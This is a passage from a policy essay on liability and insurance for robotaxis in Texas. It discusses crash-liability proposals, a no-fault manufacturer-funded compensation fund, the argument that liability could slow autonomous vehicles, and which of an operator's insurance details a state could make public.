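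The wording "100 percent" is also too broad. Read literally, the condition would make the operator pay for all 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, although the Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in only 10. A narrower version would have the operator pay whatever a human driver would owe for the same driving. That would spare injured people a dispute about software defects without making operators pay for other people's mistakes.

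Texas might need a new law to adopt the condition. According to Changing Lanes, TxDMV could add it by rule, but the department has said the statute does not even let it ask applicants for their crash history.

The newsletter cites two law review proposals in support, though both differ from its own. Mark Geistfeld's, as Abraham and Rabin describe it, would reduce liability by protecting a manufacturer from design defect claims if testing showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it had warned consumers about the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too easy to meet. Waymo's figures support them, since 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark makes its cars more than five times as safe.

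Abraham and Rabin propose a federal fund that pays for injuries from Level 4 and 5 cars, whether or not anyone was at fault. Manufacturers would finance it, at first by market share and later according to the claims their own cars cause. It would start once such cars made up 25% of registered vehicles, which is a very long way off. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), a summary by the same two scholars, gives the benefits:

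- unlimited medical expenses
- up to $1 million for lost wages
- up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries, on top of those costs
- up to $1 million for the heirs of someone killed

In return, injured people would give up most lawsuits, except where the conduct was bad enough for punitive damages. The fund would pay far more people than the current system does, but a family like Naibel Benavides Leon's, whose compensation the jury put at $59 million, would get a small fraction of that.

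*Commuting to Mars*, a published reply to Abraham and Rabin's plan, calls it sensible for the way people use cars today but warns that it could stop working if that changes. Robotaxis illustrate the concern because Abraham and Rabin would send claims through the car owner's insurer and expect most passengers to be the owner's relatives, whereas a robotaxi is owned by a company and carries strangers.

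### The objection that liability will keep good cars off the road

Marchant and Lindor argued in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) that liability law could block a technology that saves lives. When a car has no driver, the manufacturer bears more of the blame for each crash that still happens. The manufacturer will want to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers, but the jury in a design-defect case has to decide whether a slightly different design would have prevented the crash. With hindsight, an expert can almost always describe such a design, and its cost will seem small compared with a death.

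Marchant and Lindor also doubted that juries would give credit for overall safety. General Motors argued that its C/K pickup trucks were as safe overall as most vehicles, but a Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the position of the fuel tank. Congress has limited liability for other useful products, including childhood vaccines and small aircraft. Marchant and Lindor suggested similar protection for self-driving cars but admitted that it would weaken the pressure to keep improving them. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) still found manufacturers "rightfully concerned".

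This argument is about manufacturers in general, but Changing Lanes reads it more narrowly, as a warning that small firms would become uninsurable. It replies that insurers can price a known duty. Abraham and Rabin expect liability to have a minimal effect on development because the profits are large and payments into a fund would be steadier than verdicts.

The broad prediction that liability would hold back robotaxis has not come true. Waymo plans to run 20,000 cars with no federal protection from lawsuits, and verdicts such as Benavides have not stopped Tesla from expanding. The narrower prediction that liability would keep small firms out is harder to dismiss, since the biggest American fleets belong to very rich companies. But liability is unlikely to be the main reason for that. In the earlier example, a 30-car fleet would pay about $428,000 a year if an insurer priced it like human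 drivers, a tiny amount compared with the $10 billion that General Motors lost on Cruise.

The start-up's premium is still $14,000 per car, compared with $1,200 for a fleet that the insurer trusted as much as Waymo. The difference is mainly due to the start-up's lack of a track record. Shavell's work on firms suggests that this need not keep a good business out of the market, since a company that can borrow against its future profits can pay the premium. If investors will not fund a fair premium, the cars may not be worth running yet. A state that wants more competitors could help them buy insurance together, which would be better than letting them carry less and leaving injured people to bear the uninsured losses.

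### Publishing the cover

A company has fair reasons to keep its insurance private. Competitors could work out its costs from the premium, and claimants who know the limit may demand exactly that amount. The second concern is weaker than it seems, because the information comes out after a serious crash anyway. Texas law requires an operator to show proof of cover on request to the other people involved in a collision, and a defendant in a federal lawsuit must hand over any insurance agreement that might cover the judgment. Texas also bars the use of the proof of cover filed with the state as evidence of negligence at a damages trial, which reduces the risk that a large policy will prejudice a jury.

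Secrecy before a crash mostly affects people who could still act on the information, such as a city negotiating over airport pickups, a ride app choosing a partner or a cyclist deciding how much cover of their own to buy. A state could publish the facts they need and keep the rest for its own staff:

| Public | For the regulator only |
| --- | --- |
| The permit holder and the insured companies | The premium |
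| The insurer's name, or the fact that the company self-insures | Cash and reserves for claims |
| Limits per crash and per year | The size of the retention |
| Whether a parent has guaranteed the debts | Claims history and test results given to the insurer |
| Exclusions that affect injured people | Contracts with suppliers |

The retention is the hardest item to classify as public or confidential. It is very important for judging whether the company can pay, but a claimant's lawyer could also use it to see which claims the company will pay itself and may be most eager to settle. A regulator could give the public most of the benefit by checking the retention against the company's cash each year and publishing only whether the company passed. Texas would need a new law to do this because its regulator does not see the policies.
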